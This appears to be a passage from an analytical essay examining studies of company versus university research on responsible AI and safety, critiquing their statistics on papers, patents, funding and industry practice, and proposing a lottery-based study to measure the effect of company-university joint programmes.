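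In a manual check of 500 papers, the classifier was right 92.4 per cent of the time. Responsible AI papers are so rare in the full collection that a classifier which never found any would be right for more than 99 per cent of randomly chosen papers, so this figure is less reassuring than it sounds. The better evidence is that two other methods, a keyword search designed with eight experts and a Google language model, showed the same gap between companies and universities.

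Of the 519 firms that had published any AI research, 34.5 per cent had published at least one paper on responsible AI. That share partly reflects how many AI papers each firm had published. If every AI paper had a 2 per cent chance of being about responsible AI, a firm with two papers would have a 4 per cent chance of having at least one on the subject, while a firm with 200 would have a 98 per cent chance. Comparing the 100 leading firms with the 100 universities is fairer because the two groups published similar amounts of conventional AI research. The firms published less on responsible AI, although IBM, Google and Microsoft had rates close to those of elite universities.

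Ahmed and colleagues also counted papers with at least one company author. Their share stayed between 20 and 23 per cent at the three responsible AI conferences from 2018 to 2022, while it rose from 29 to 37 per cent at ten conventional AI conferences. Silva counted 138 papers accepted at the responsible AI conferences in 2020 and 300 in 2022, so the number with company authors probably doubled even though their share was steady.

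Counting papers this way gives a paper by nine professors and one company intern the same weight as one written entirely at Google. As a check, Ahmed and colleagues gave each author an equal share of the paper and divided that share equally among the author's affiliations. A paper by two professors, a company scientist and someone employed by both a university and a company would count as (0 + 0 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.375 of a company paper. Companies' share still doubled in conventional AI and hardly changed in responsible AI.

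The two comparisons can both be right because they measure different things. Much of the "safety and reliability" category is work on alignment and testing, where companies are strong. The "responsible AI" category includes more work on rights, ethics and social effects. A joint programme could therefore raise a department's share of safety papers while lowering its share of responsible AI papers, and either partner could choose to report the more flattering figure.

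### Two limits of the topic comparison

Ahmed and colleagues compared the subjects of 10,408 responsible AI abstracts written only by university authors and 391 written only by company authors, grouping them by vocabulary. Company papers clustered around bias, explanations of AI decisions, algorithmic fairness and how people interact with AI, while university papers dealt more with moral questions, equity and the needs of users and communities. Privacy and data governance were common in both. At the conventional AI conferences, by contrast, companies and universities worked on largely the same themes.

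The comparison left out every paper that companies and universities had written together. This was sensible for telling the two groups apart, since a joint paper could reflect either side's priorities, but it also removed the kind of paper that a joint programme produces. Of the 50 most-cited papers from the three responsible AI conferences, 19 were collaborations between company authors and people outside the companies (25 had a company author, and six of those had company authors alone).

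Adding the joint papers to the analysis would be fairly easy. If their topics resembled those of company papers, that would be consistent with company influence, though selection could also explain it. Yamauchi and Katsurai's classifier could barely distinguish joint papers from others, which is a reason not to expect a large difference, but it covered AI research in general.

The other limit is that the data end in 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared. Ninety-three per cent of the safety papers that Silva found at conferences between 2020 and 2025 date from 2023 or later. Ahmed and colleagues also cite reports that several technology firms cut their responsible AI teams in 2023. Their results therefore give later studies a good baseline but don't reliably show what companies and universities publish now.

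### Citations need the right denominator

If research changes what companies make, some trace of it might appear in their patents. Ahmed and colleagues counted the papers from 2010 to 2022 that American patents cited:

| Papers cited in patents | Responsible AI | Conventional AI |
|---|---|---|
| With company authors | 88 | 7,532 |
| With university authors | 396 | 15,236 |

The gap is very large, but there are also far fewer responsible AI papers to cite. A fair comparison would use the percentage of each kind of paper cited by at least one patent, which depends heavily on how responsible AI is defined. If the 396 university papers came from the 10,408 that the classifier attributed to universities alone, the rate would be 3.8 per cent. Adding the 30,326 papers from the keyword search would reduce it to 1 per cent. The rate for university papers on all subjects was 2.9 per cent. The two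 totals for responsible AI are inexact, but they show that patents could be citing its papers at a higher or lower rate than average.

A separate search of 141,770 AI patents found citations to only three company papers and 17 university papers on responsible AI. The patents run only to 2018, the first year for which the data include papers from the responsible AI conferences, so they could hardly have cited much of this work. Patents from IBM, Microsoft and Google cited responsible AI research most, and these firms also published a lot of it. This fits the idea of absorptive capacity, that companies learn to use research partly by doing some, but it could also reflect that big firms have more patents and papers.

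### Following the money

Another way to study company influence is to look at who funded a paper. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) identified the funders of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, mainly using the papers' acknowledgements.

| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Share of all papers | Median citations |
|---|---|---|---|
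| Company | 4,801 | 10% | 86 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 51% | 44 |
| None | 19,820 | 40% | 10 |

The company-funded share rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies were releasing more work outside conferences, as Meta did with its LLaMA model.

Their best-known result is that 12 per cent of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4 per cent of those with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each, and it doesn't grow in proportion to the size of a group. For example, if four papers have 10, 4, 3 and 1 citations, three of them have at least three citations, so h is 3, or 75 per cent of the number of papers.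 Adding four more papers with the same citation counts raises h only to 4, or 50 per cent, although the new papers are cited just as often. Company-funded papers were the smallest group, so this calculation is biased in their favour.

The median is a fairer measure, and it is also much higher for company-funded papers. This doesn't show that company money made the papers influential, because companies may choose researchers who are already famous, and they fund software that thousands of later papers cite. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and conclude that funding explains 13.3 per cent of the variation. But the proportion explained is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2 per cent.

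The evidence that company-funded research is insular is weak. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than the other groups did on average, but the preference for papers with the same funding status was even stronger among publicly funded and unfunded papers. Company-funded papers also drew on a slightly narrower range of fields. The ten fields they cited most received 77 per cent of their citations, compared with 75 per cent for papers with other funding and 72 per cent for unfunded papers. These results suggest that company-funded researchers read much the same literature as everyone else. The study did not sort papers into safety, ethics and other subjects, so it does not show whether company money moves researchers towards or away from safety and ethics.

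Acknowledgements and affiliations often give different answers about the same paper.

| Type of paper | Does it acknowledge company money? | Does it list a company affiliation? |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's project on a company grant | Usually | No |
| Work by company scientists alone | Often not, because authors seldom acknowledge their salaries | Yes |
| Work by a joint laboratory | Usually | Yes, if company staff are among the authors |
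| A professor's project that used free computing credits | Sometimes | No |

Funding acknowledgements and author affiliations give very different pictures of company involvement. In 2022, 9 per cent of the papers in Gnewuch and Ruas's study acknowledged company funding, while Ahmed and colleagues found company authors on 37 per cent of papers at conventional AI conferences. Each study covered ten conferences, and seven were the same. Many papers by company employees must therefore be in the "public or non-profit" or "none" rows of the funding table, which makes the comparison between funders less clear. For a joint programme, the partners' own list of projects and staff would be more accurate than either record.

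None of the four studies compares the same researchers before and after they start taking company money, so neither kind of record, as the studies use it, shows what happens to a researcher who does. Such a comparison would remove one large source of error, the lasting differences between researchers who take company money and those who don't. It would still need a comparison group, because almost everyone in AI has moved towards safety since 2023.

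### Whether research reaches products

Engineers can use a published test or a free software tool without that use appearing in a patent. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 interview, survey and observational studies of people who develop AI in companies, from 2019 to August 2025.

Before 2022, few study participants knew of the software toolkits for measuring fairness, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn or IBM's AI Fairness 360. Since 2023, studies have described people using these tools in their daily work and adapting them. Developers in an earlier study had discovered bias "by happenstance", but some companies now have regular procedures and specialist staff.

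Using a tool does not guarantee a better product. Some developers tried to make a model fair by deleting the column that recorded people's sex, which often fails because other details, such as occupation, can reveal it. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to justify the model. More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave responsible AI less priority than developing and launching products. Similar numbers reported that staff lacked the necessary knowledge, or that the guidance was too abstract to use.

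Universities' share of this progress is also unclear. Companies built the best-known toolkits but drew on academic research. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, examined 95 studies of fairness in software and found little collaboration with industry. Most of the methods scored low to medium for technology readiness, on a scale that runs from a basic idea to a system proven in use. Researchers had concentrated on correcting the output of finished models and worked less on the causes of bias or on earlier stages of development. The review excluded evaluations of existing tools, so it may understate the field's maturity.

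Of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 relied mainly on interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Interviews can show that an engineer uses a fairness tool, but not what the product would have been like without it. Regulation is a plausible alternative explanation for any change, since many participants said that existing or expected laws had persuaded their managers to pay for this work. Five of the nine reviewers work for Microsoft, which has an interest in the subject, although they are often critical of companies.

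In one study in the review, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought that AI ethics had become more important in the meantime. But public attention to AI had grown everywhere in those years, so the interviews cannot isolate the effect of anything their own companies did. The review also contains little on generative AI, so it cannot establish how far research on responsible AI reaches the companies that build the leading models.

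### A study that could identify an effect

The best way to deal with selection is a lottery. Suppose a public funder receives applications from 90 research groups that all meet its standard, and draws lots to divide them equally:

- 30 groups join a joint programme with a company, which has safety and societal impact on its agenda;
- 30 groups get the same amount of money for the same subjects, but no company partner;
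- 30 groups go on a waiting list.

Comparing the joint programme with the waiting list would measure its total effect. Comparing it with the groups that have money but no company partner would show what the company adds besides money, such as data and contact with engineers, and what it takes away. This would finally test the claim that safety and societal research has more effect inside a joint programme than outside one.

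The evaluators should follow all 90 groups for several years before and after the draw, including people who leave. Because groups may relabel their existing work, independent readers who don't know which group a paper came from should classify each project by the question it investigates, using the full text and definitions fixed in advance. Safety, ethics and societal impact should be counted separately. The evaluators should measure staff time and money as well as papers, because a four-year study of trainee lawyers and a chatbot test developed in a few months may each produce one paper.

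The study should also cover the company's own research. If a company pays a university for safety research and cuts spending on its internal safety team by the same amount, the university's agenda changes without any increase in the total amount of safety research.

Such a study has to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs roughly

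n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² papers.

For the invented department's difference between 18 and 16 per cent, n is about 5,500. At 200 papers a year, the department would need nearly 28 years to publish that many. If each of the 30 groups in the lottery published ten papers a year for five years, the evaluators would have 1,500 papers per arm, enough to detect a difference of about 4 percentage points. Both comparisons would need more papers than these figures suggest, because papers from the same group tend to be alike. No single laboratory could supply this evidence, so several funders would have to pool their results.

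Companies may refuse a lottery because they want to choose their partners. A funder could then compare successful applicants with those whose scores fell just short, who are likely to be similar in most other ways. The National Science Foundation could try this with its records from the Amazon fairness programme by checking what both groups published in the following years. The programme funded only 34 projects, so the comparison could detect only a large effect.

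A single laboratory can at least keep records that make a later study possible. The Imperial lab could publish how much staff time goes to each of its three strands, and list the proposals it turned down and why. Most of its doctoral students are not due until October 2027, so there is time to record what their supervisors and similar researchers in other departments are working on before the students arrive.
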